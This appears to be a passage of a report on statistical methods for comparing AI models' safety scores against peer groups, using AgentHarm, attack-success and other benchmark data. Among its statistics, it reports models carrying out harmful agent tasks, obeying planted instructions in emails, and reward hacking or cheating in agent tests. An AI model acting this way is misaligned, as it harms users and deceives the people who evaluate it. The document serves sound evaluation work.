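| Peer group | Peers' scores | Median | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other open-weight models above 100 billion parameters | 0.39, 0.76 | 0.575 | 1.32 | Pass |
| All other open-weight models | 0.11, 0.22, 0.39, 0.40, 0.61, 0.65, 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.90 | Flag |
| All 17 other models | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.90 | Flag |
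| Models within 5 GPQA points | 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.69 | 0.245 | 3.10 | Flag |
| Models within 6 GPQA points | 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.40, 0.61, 0.69 | 0.325 | 2.34 | Flag |

It passes among the largest open-weight models because one of its two peers there, Mixtral-8x22B, has the same score. Both are Mistral models, and each makes the other look normal. If an evaluator allowed only one model per developer, DeepSeek-V3 would be the only peer and the ratio would be 1.95.

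The size group also depends on the size range chosen. Replacing the 100-billion cut-off with "within a factor of two" removes DeepSeek-V3 and adds three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. The median becomes 0.505 and the ratio 1.505, just high enough for a flag. Since the table rounds scores to two decimals, the true ratio could be on either side of 1.5.

The result is firmer for the capability group, but the ratio still falls from 3.10 to 2.34 when the distance limit rises from five points to six, which adds Qwen-2.5-72B (5.1 points away) and Llama-3.3-70B (exactly 6.0). Both limits are narrower than the data justify. GPQA has 198 questions, and Wang and colleagues found a typical standard error of 3.3 points per model in their own runs, so the margin of error on the difference between two models is about nine points. The developers reported the GPQA figures in the table themselves,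 so test conditions may have varied.

Mistral-Large has seven peers and a ratio of 1.90 at a distance of nine points. It gets a flag at every distance large enough to include at least one peer, and the ratio never falls below 1.6. An evaluator can therefore say with some confidence that Mistral-Large did more harmful work than models of similar ability, but not that it did three times as much.

A company that has already bought hardware for a very large open-weight model might use the size group in which DeepSeek-V3 isn't flagged. With only three candidates, the company doesn't need a flag to see that DeepSeek-V3 scored about half as much as the other two.

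### GPT-4.1-nano

GPT-4.1-nano scores 0.58, much nearer the middle of the table. The median of all 17 other models is 0.40, so its ratio is 1.45 and it passes. Comparing it with only the nine other closed-weight models lowers the median to 0.38 and raises the ratio to 1.53, so it gets a flag.

Whether GPT-4.1-nano is flagged depends on a difference of 0.02 between two medians. The limit among closed-weight models is 1.5 × 0.38, or 0.57, and the model's score of 0.58 is only 0.01 above it. Each of the 44 tasks contributes up to 0.023 to the average, so if the model had refused one task that it completed, its score would have fallen to about 0.56 and it would have passed. The flag could also disappear with unrounded figures, since the ratio of the model's score to the median could be anywhere from 1.49 to 1.56.

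A customer choosing among closed-weight services has good reason to use the closed-weight group, but would learn more from a description such as "slightly worse than most of its rivals on one run" than from a flag.

### Six models compared

The next table applies four groupings to six of the models, with the number of peers in brackets. The size bands are below 15 billion parameters, 70 to 72 billion, and above 100 billion.

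| Model | All others | Same weight status | Same size band | Within 5 GPQA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.90, flag (17) | 1.90, flag (7) | 1.32, pass (2) | 3.10, flag (4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.73, flag (17) | 1.82, flag (9) | Size unknown | 1.38, pass (2) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.63, flag (17) | 1.63, flag (7) | 5.91, flag (1) | 5.91, flag (1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.53, flag (17) | 1.53, flag (7) | 1.97, flag (2) | 1.53, flag (5) |
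| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.45, pass (17) | 1.53, flag (9) | Size unknown | 1.45, pass (5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55, pass (17) | 0.36, pass (7) | 0.44, pass (2) | 0.45, pass (6) |

Llama-3.1-70B passes under every peer group, and its ratio is never close to the limit. That is a much stronger result than Llama-3.3-70B's four flags, three of which have a ratio of 1.53. Widening the capability distance to six points adds Mistral-Large to Llama-3.3-70B's group, which lowers the ratio to 1.31 and removes the flag.

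Mistral-Nemo is still flagged at six points, with three peers and a ratio of 3.42. Its two ratios of 5.91 come from a single peer, Llama-3.1-8B, which has the lowest score in the table and may have got that score partly by failing. The ratio of 1.63 against all other models is a better estimate of how unusual Mistral-Nemo is. GPT-4o-mini passes because one of its two capability peers, Mistral-Large, raises the median.

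These two Llama models have the same developer and number of parameters, and their GPQA scores differ by 3.3 points. Yet Llama-3.3-70B's harmful-task score is almost three times as high. None of the groupings explains this difference. Meta may have trained the newer model to be more willing or more skilled with tools, and counting refusals separately would help to tell which.

In the same data, a verdict can also change with the measure, even when the peer group stays fixed. Wang and colleagues report how often the 18 models resisted planted instructions. Compared with all other models, Llama-3.1-70B is flagged because its attack success rate is 65%, 3.4 times the median. Mistral-Large passes with a rate of 19%, 0.9 times the median of its peers, and GPT-4.1-nano has the lowest rate, at 6%. Someone building an agent that reads strangers' emails could reasonably prefer either of these two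 models to Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B passes every AgentHarm comparison.

### Groups too small for a verdict

Matching on capability to within five GPQA points leaves half of the 18 models with two peers or fewer. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini have none, Mistral-Nemo has one, and six others have two. Combining criteria shrinks the groups further. Mistral-Large has no peers if they must also have open weights and more than 100 billion parameters.

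The median of two scores is their average, so one extreme peer can determine the result of the comparison. Suppose an evaluator compared Mistral-Large with every possible peer group of a given size drawn from the other 17 models.

| Number of peers | Share of groups in which Mistral-Large passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 9 | 9% |
| 17 | 0% |

Five peers are hardly better than two here because the scores are so spread out. Six of the other 17 models score above 0.5, and a group of five can easily include three of them. Real peer groups aren't chosen at random, but an evaluator with two or three plausible ways to define a small group has a fair chance of finding one that lets a bad model pass.

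In a small group, a flag can also depend on whether the model counts as one of its own peers. The eight open-weight scores have a large gap between 0.40 and 0.61. The median of the other seven scores is 0.61 for any model below the gap and 0.40 for any model above it, so the rule flags all four models above it, half the group. If Llama-3.3-70B counted as one of its own peers, the median would be 0.505, its ratio would fall to 1.21, and it would pass. A flag that depends on this choice is weak, but leaving the model out is still better, because otherwise a risky model's own score can raise the median it is compared with.

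In this table, a peer group of one or two models is too small to support a verdict in either direction. A group of four can support one only when the ratio is far from the limit. Mistral-Large's ratio of 3.10, for example, stays above 3 if any one of its four peers is removed. GPT-4.1-nano's ratio of 1.53 is too close to the limit to support a verdict, even with nine peers.

### What the table lacks

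The table omits four of the 22 models Wang and colleagues evaluated, because DeepSeek-R1, Command-R, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B lacked usable results on at least one of its tests. All four are open-weight, so their absence affects the open-weight group much more than the other. With them included, Mistral-Large would have 11 open-weight peers and would stay flagged against them only if at least two of the four scored below 0.51. It would stay flagged against all other models even if all four had the worst possible score, since the median would rise only to 0.49 and the ratio would be 1.55.

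Grouping models by compute requires each model's training token count or a direct estimate of its training operations. Developers have published token counts for five of the eight open-weight models. The earlier formula gives about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for Llama-3.3-70B, and Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 are all within a factor of two of that. Their median score is 0.39, which gives Llama-3.3-70B a ratio of 1.56 and another narrow flag. The other three open-weight models, which have three of the four worst scores in the table, can't be placed in a compute group because their developer, Mistral, doesn't appear to have published their token counts.

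Outside estimates could fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, keeps a table with columns for training compute, confidence, access to the weights, and a capability index with upper and lower bounds. An evaluator could join such a table to a list of safety scores if both identify the exact model version, which a name like "Mistral-Large" does not.

Grouping the models by deployment mode would require even more information. Wang and colleagues reached every model through an API, so they tested GPT-4o with whatever filters OpenAI had active and Llama-3.1-70B as a copy on some company's servers, possibly compressed or filtered. An evaluator would need to know the host, compression and filters for every row, and would also need results from a control model tested in two modes. Without this information, any difference between an open-weight model and a closed-weight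 one could be partly due to how they were hosted.

### The same exercise on current models

Current leaderboards rarely show safety scores, size, openness and capability together. Artificial Analysis comes close, as it ranks open-weight models separately and charts safety against its intelligence score. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks models on six tests of risky behaviour, next to leaderboards for text and vision. The main obstacle to showing all four together is still that the sizes of most closed-weight models are undisclosed.

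Gray Swan's reward-hacking results cover 20 models labeled by openness, which is enough to test one kind of reversal. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant ran five times. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has a rate of 18.6%. The published figures omit some models' rates but still limit what the medians can be.

Four of the 20 models are open-weight, so Hydrogen has 15 closed-weight peers, and their median is the eighth-lowest rate. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0%, so the median is at most 8.0%. Hydrogen's ratio is therefore at least 2.3, and it gets a flag.

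Hydrogen passes when compared with the open-weight models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) places open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst on this test. The lowest of the four open-weight rates is 16.6%, so their median is at least that high and Hydrogen's ratio is at most 1.12. When Hydrogen is compared with all 19 other models, the ratio could be from 1.1 to 2.3, and whether it passes depends on rates that the published summaries leave out.

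Hydrogen's flag among closed-weight models looks fairly secure. Individual rates are imprecise (Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but the closed-weight median would have to reach 12.4% for Hydrogen to pass.

The best open-weight model shows the same reversal. Its rate of 16.6% is the lowest of the four open-weight models, so it is certain to pass among them. But that rate is at least about 1.5 times the median of the 16 closed-weight models, which is at most 11%. A developer could truthfully advertise it as the most honest open-weight agent in the test, while a rival could truthfully say that it cheats more than the median closed-weight model.

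A complete calculation is possible with an older leaderboard, the October 2025 release of AIR-Bench, a test that covers operational, content, societal and legal risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced its scores for eight models, four closed-weight and four open-weight. Subtracting each score from 1 gives a figure where higher is worse.

| Model | Weights | 1 − score | All others | Closed-weight peers | Open-weight peers |
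|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.60 | 2.31, flag | 6.00, flag | 1.62, flag |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.29 | 1.12, pass | 1.61, flag | 0.64, pass |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.26 | 0.90, pass | 2.60, flag | 0.70, pass |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 0.21 | 0.72, pass | 1.17, pass | 0.47, pass |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly better than the median of all its peers but is flagged when compared with closed-weight peers alone. It has only three closed-weight peers, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, score 0.07 and 0.10. If Grok-4 were the only peer, Gemini would pass easily.

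Gemini shows the same pattern on a version of HarmBench, which is part of the HELM Safety results that the Future of Life Institute also reproduced. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends the 400 harmful requests directly, without the attack methods of the original test. Gemini's ratio is 1.03 against the five other models with results and 4.4 against the three closed-weight ones. On SimpleSafetyTests, from the same set of results, the ratio for the closed-weight group is undefined because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have perfect scores, which makes the median shortfall zero.

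On some leaderboards, changing the peer group doesn't change any verdicts. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page scores 17 models out of 100 on an index based partly on the EU's AI Act. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent comes last with 60. Its shortfall of 40 points is 1.4 times the median shortfall of all the other models and just under 1.5 times that of the other closed-weight models, so it passes against either group, as does every model above it. But the overall score is an average, which hides large differences. On one component, Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent scores 68 and the median of the other models is 96, so its shortfall is eight times the median shortfall. An evaluator who applied the rule only to the overall score would miss this.

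## Testing whether the verdict holds and reporting it

Several verdicts in the AgentHarm results depended on one task or one peer. An evaluator can run five checks before publishing a verdict, and each catches a different mistake. The first two need only the models' scores and the number of prompts.

### Sampling error

A rate measured on 400 prompts is only an estimate of how the model would behave on all prompts of that kind. Pal gives a 95% interval for each rate, which extends about 5 points either way when the rate is near 50%. For the ratio of two rates, the usual approximation is:

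95% interval = ratio × e<sup>±1.96s</sup>, where s = √(1/x<sub>1</sub> − 1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/x<sub>2</sub> − 1/n<sub>2</sub>)

Here x is the number of successful attacks or violations, and n is the number of prompts. The table applies the formula to three pairs of models in Pal's study, with counts out of 400 rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Comparison | Successes out of 400 | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
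|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3.1-70B, adversarial requests | 164 and 70 | 2.34 | 1.84 to 2.99 |
| Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, adversarial requests | 102 and 70 | 1.46 | 1.11 to 1.91 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, plain requests | 14 and 7 | 2.00 | 0.82 to 4.90 |

With a limit of 1.5, only Mixtral's flag is secure. Phi passes, but its true ratio could easily be above the limit. Llama-3.1-70B is flagged on plain requests, although it may be no riskier than Qwen. Ratios are imprecise when violations are rare, because almost all the information comes from the few prompts that produced a violation. At those rates, the evaluator would need about 3,900 prompts for the whole interval to be above 1.5.

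The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison usually gives a narrower interval. The formula also leaves out variation between runs of a hosted model, which is why Pal recommends at least three runs.

Reporting the chance that the true ratio exceeds the limit is more informative than reporting a bare flag. The invented model from earlier had a violation rate of 12% on 1,000 prompts, against a median of 7%, which gives a ratio of 1.71. If we treat the median as the rate of a single model, there is roughly an 82% chance that the true ratio is above 1.5. Few published comparisons include anything like this. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles about benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

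### Removing one model or one developer

A precise rate doesn't help if the result depends on which models are in the group. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm safety with how often models recognised harmless behaviour as harmless. With seven models, the two scores had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harm and overreacting to harmless behaviour. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

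They then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of these sets, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction, about as often as would be expected from two unrelated rankings. Even 18 models weren't enough for a stable estimate, since leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. Another correlation in the same study, between recognising harmless behaviour and general knowledge, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

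An evaluator can test a flag in the same way, by removing each peer in turn and then all the peers from each developer. In the AgentHarm results, GPT-4.1-nano passes against all 17 other models with a ratio of 1.45, and still passes whichever one the evaluator removes. But without the three Mistral models, or without the other five OpenAI models, its ratio rises to 1.51 and it gets a flag. Removing one model at a time misses this because a developer's models tend to be on the same side of the median or to outnumber those of other developers.

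The evaluator also needs the sampling check. Llama-3.3-70B is still flagged in the comparison with all the other models when any one model or developer is removed, but it might not be if it completed one fewer task.

### Judge error that differs between models

Most evaluators use an automated judge to decide which replies are violations. In Pal's study, one person rechecked about 80 replies per model and measured agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across the 12 models, the correlation between kappa and the attack success rate was −0.96, so the judge was least reliable on the models that looked riskiest. The judge's confidence was a poor guide to its reliability, since the correlation between confidence and kappa was only 0.31.

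Pal therefore ran a stress test, subtracting each model's share of incoherent replies from its attack success rate as if the judge had wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success.

| Model | Attack success rate | After the stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.4% | 15.3% |

Pal's abstract states that Phi-3.5-mini's lead does not survive this test, but the paper's figures show that it does. Phi's 8-point disadvantage against the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does nearly disappear. The test isn't a worst case, because the judge may also have misjudged coherent replies.

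Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much damage judge error can do. If *a* is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × a + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − a)

In the paper's example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of the real successes against the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. For the second system, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures.

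The problem is worse at low rates. Suppose two models both break the standard on 2% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of the violations. If the judge also wrongly marks 1% of one model's safe replies as violations and 4% of the other's, the measured rates are 2.8% and 5.7%. The judge's errors alone give the second model a ratio of about 2 and get it flagged. Ghosh and colleagues argue that AILuminate's ratios cancel out much of the judge's bias, but this holds only if the judge makes similar mistakes on the model and the reference.

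The remedy is to have people recheck a sample of replies from every model and to publish the judge's error rates for each model, because an average across all models would hide the problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues also require that the rates being compared measure the same thing. They found a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. If each try has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 tries will work 98% of the time. An evaluator who takes peers' rates from different papers therefore needs to check how many tries each paper allowed.

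The prompts also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from another study and judged that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A test with such prompts could flag a model for giving helpful answers to acceptable requests.

### Tests that no longer separate models

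Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score anyone is likely to reach. They found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

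Safety tests have the same problem. XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and AIMS's *XSTest* page marks it as saturated. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page also marks as saturated a test based on 995 adversarial prompts. Counting SimpleSafetyTests, the problem affects three of the five tests in HELM Safety.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index:

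saturation = e<sup>−R²</sup>, where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart, but it depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of prompts rather than the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate their results. On a 400-prompt test where the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 95%, this gives an index of 0.76, which they class as high saturation. Using 400 itself gives 0.005, in their lowest class. When they recalculated the index for their benchmarks using the full number of prompts, the ranking stayed similar but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same class. An evaluator should therefore treat a "saturated" label as a warning and calculate the interval for the models being compared.

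A saturated test can still support a flag. If 20 peers fail on 0% to 1% of prompts and a new model fails on 15%, something is wrong with the new model, even though the test can't show which of the 20 is safest. Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models are indistinguishable but far from the best possible score. In a safety test, that could mean a group of models that all fail on about 40% of prompts, so each would pass when compared with the others.

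### Missing peers

Peers without results may differ from those with them. On one AILuminate results page, MLCommons grades three systems and lists three more that met its requirements but have no grade: xAI's Grok-3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, and Nvidia's modified version of Llama 3.3. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

A provider that expects a bad grade has the most to gain from opting out, although MLCommons doesn't give each provider's reason. If the riskiest systems are often missing, the median is too low and the remaining systems look worse than they should. Suppose three tested peers have violation rates of 4%, 6% and 8%, and three others opted out. A model at 12% has twice the median rate and gets a flag. But if all three missing systems have rates above 8%, the median of the six is also above 8% and the model passes.

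The evaluator can check whether missing scores could change the verdict by filling them in with every plausible value. Wang and colleagues did this for two models that lacked AgentHarm results. The capability-adjusted correlation between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks was +0.72, and it stayed between +0.46 and +0.78 whatever scores they gave those two models, so the missing results couldn't have reversed its direction. If a flag does change with the values filled in, the evaluator should name the systems with missing scores and leave the verdict open.

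### Lessons from hospital and school league tables

Statisticians had similar arguments about ranking schools and hospitals decades ago. In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) compared exam results from 325 English schools and colleges. After adjusting for students' earlier results, they estimated that about two thirds of all pairs of institutions couldn't be told apart. They concluded that such rankings can help identify institutions for further study but can't support definitive judgments about individual ones. It is sensible to treat a flag on an AI model as a reason for further study too.

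They also describe a study of hospital death rates that calculated the chance that a hospital's adjusted rate was more than 50% above the median. This uses a limit of 1.5 times the median but accounts for uncertainty.

The institutions being ranked can also manipulate the adjustment. After New York began comparing hospitals and surgeons by death rates adjusted for how ill their patients were, the reported share of heart-bypass patients with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Recording more risk factors makes a surgeon's adjusted results look better. An AI developer could similarly influence its model's peer group if evaluators match models using capability scores that developers report themselves.

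Peer groups have also changed which hospitals are penalised. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, cuts payments to hospitals whose patients too often return within 30 days. It used to compare every hospital with the national average, but since the 2019 fiscal year it has compared each one with the median of hospitals with a similar share of low-income patients. McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method*, applied both methods to the same results for 3,173 hospitals. The verdict changed for 306 of them: the new method penalised 89 that the old one had not, and spared 217 that the old one had penalised.

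The justification for grouping hospitals by how poor their patients are is that hospitals have little control over it. That justification is much weaker for AI models, because developers choose how large, capable and open their models are. A developer can't excuse a high violation rate by pointing to a property it chose, unless the people relying on the comparison need models with that property.

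About 75% of the hospitals still faced penalties under the new method, partly because a hospital could be penalized for doing worse than the median on just one of several conditions. A safety test that covers many types of harm can flag many models for the same reason. If a model has a 5% chance of a false flag on each of 12 independent types, it has a 46% chance of at least one false flag. The evaluator should choose the most important types in advance or use a stricter limit for each.

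Hospital statisticians often use a funnel plot, which shows each hospital's death rate against its number of patients. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, explain how to draw one. If every hospital had the same underlying rate *p*, about 99.8% of those with *n* patients would fall within these limits:

p ± 3.09 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

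The limits narrow as *n* grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Hospitals differ by more than chance would explain, even after adjustment for differences in their patients, so statisticians often widen the limits. According to REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research, the widened limits become almost parallel at high volumes.

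The choice of method can still change the verdict. Pavlou and colleagues applied several methods to heart surgery in 41 hospitals and found three outliers in total, but only one was identified by every method. A hospital inside the limits isn't necessarily as good as the others, either. A Dutch study of intensive care units, *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, warns that even units inside the limits may differ systematically.

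The analogy fails when we apply a funnel plot to Pal's 12 AI models, because the plot flags either nearly all of them or none. Their average adversarial attack success rate was 36.5%. With 400 prompts, the 99.8% limits are about 29% and 44%, and 11 of the 12 models fall outside them. If we widen the limits to allow for the spread between models, even the narrower 95% range runs from below zero to about 83%, and no model is an outlier.

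Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's methods assume that, after adjustment, institutions are broadly similar and can be treated as draws from one population. The methods can then improve an uncertain estimate by moving it towards the average. There are few AI models, and many were made from others through further training or distillation, so ten models may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Moving a risky model's estimate towards the average of such a group could hide a real problem.

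AI evaluators can give every model the same prompts, whereas hospital statisticians can't send the same patients to every hospital. Evaluators therefore don't need to adjust for some models having received harder prompts.

### When developers choose the peers

Developers decide which tests and which rivals appear in their release documents. They have many tests to choose from, as Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents from major developers. There appears to be no well-documented case of a developer choosing peers to make a safety result look better, but there is a documented example of selective reporting that affects which rivals can be compared.

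*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models show their strongest results. The study describes such gaps as often deliberate, but lists saturation, cost and strategy as possible reasons. A developer that uses published scores to compare its model on MMLU will therefore miss some of its strongest rivals even if it didn't choose to exclude them, and the same could happen with an old safety test.

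Outsiders will find it harder to detect that a developer tried several peer groups and published the best result. Mistral-Large, for example, passes against about a fifth of all possible groups of five peers. A developer that tried five random groups of this size would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one that the model passes against.

The usual remedy is to fix the group before seeing the results. The evaluator writes a rule for including models, such as "every model on sale on 1 November that can run on our server", and publishes it with a date that others can verify. A rule is better than a list of names because outsiders can use it to check whether any eligible model was left out. The verifiable date also matters. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and analysis rules before each stage of their study, but they describe all their analyses as exploratory because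 their notes had no independent timestamp and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

Fixing the group in advance offers less protection here than in a medical trial, because rivals' safety scores are often already public. A developer could look them up, write a rule that selects weak peers, and truthfully say it chose the rule before testing its own model. It should therefore also report the result against a group someone else defined, or against every model with a score on the same test.

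### A one-page reporting template

The example in the last column is invented. The seven peers in its main group have violation rates of 3%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 10%.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who will use the comparison, and for what | A hospital is choosing a model to summarise patient letters on its own servers |
| Measure | The test, the number of prompts and tries, and the judge's error rates for each model | Violation rate on 1,000 prompts with one try each; staff rechecked 100 replies per model and published the errors |
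| Version and mode | The exact model, its compression, system prompt and filters, and the test date | 8-bit weights released on 1 October, with the hospital's system prompt and no filters; tested on 10 November |
| Inclusion rule | The rule for choosing peers, and when the evaluator fixed it | Models that fit the server and summarise well enough; fixed on 2 November, before any safety tests |
| Exclusions | Every model that meets the rule but has no result, and why | One model, whose licence bars testing |
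| Limit | The ratio or rate that triggers a flag | More than 1.5 times the peers' median |
| Result in the main group | The rates, the ratio and its uncertainty | 12% against a median of 6%; ratio 2.0, flag; about a 97% chance that the true ratio exceeds 1.5 |
| Result in a second group | The same figures for a different set of peers | All open-weight models with results on the test: median 9%; ratio 1.33, pass; about a 19% chance |
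| What would reverse the verdict | The smallest plausible changes that would do so | Four more peers with rates of 8% or higher, or proof that 30 of the model's 120 violations were judge errors |

In this example, the flag remains when any one peer is removed, and adding the excluded model couldn't reverse it, whatever that model's violation rate. The hospital should therefore rely on the flag, since the main group contains the models it could use instead. The developer could still truthfully advertise that its model passes against all open-weight models, but anyone who reads the full page would see why that result matters less to the hospital.
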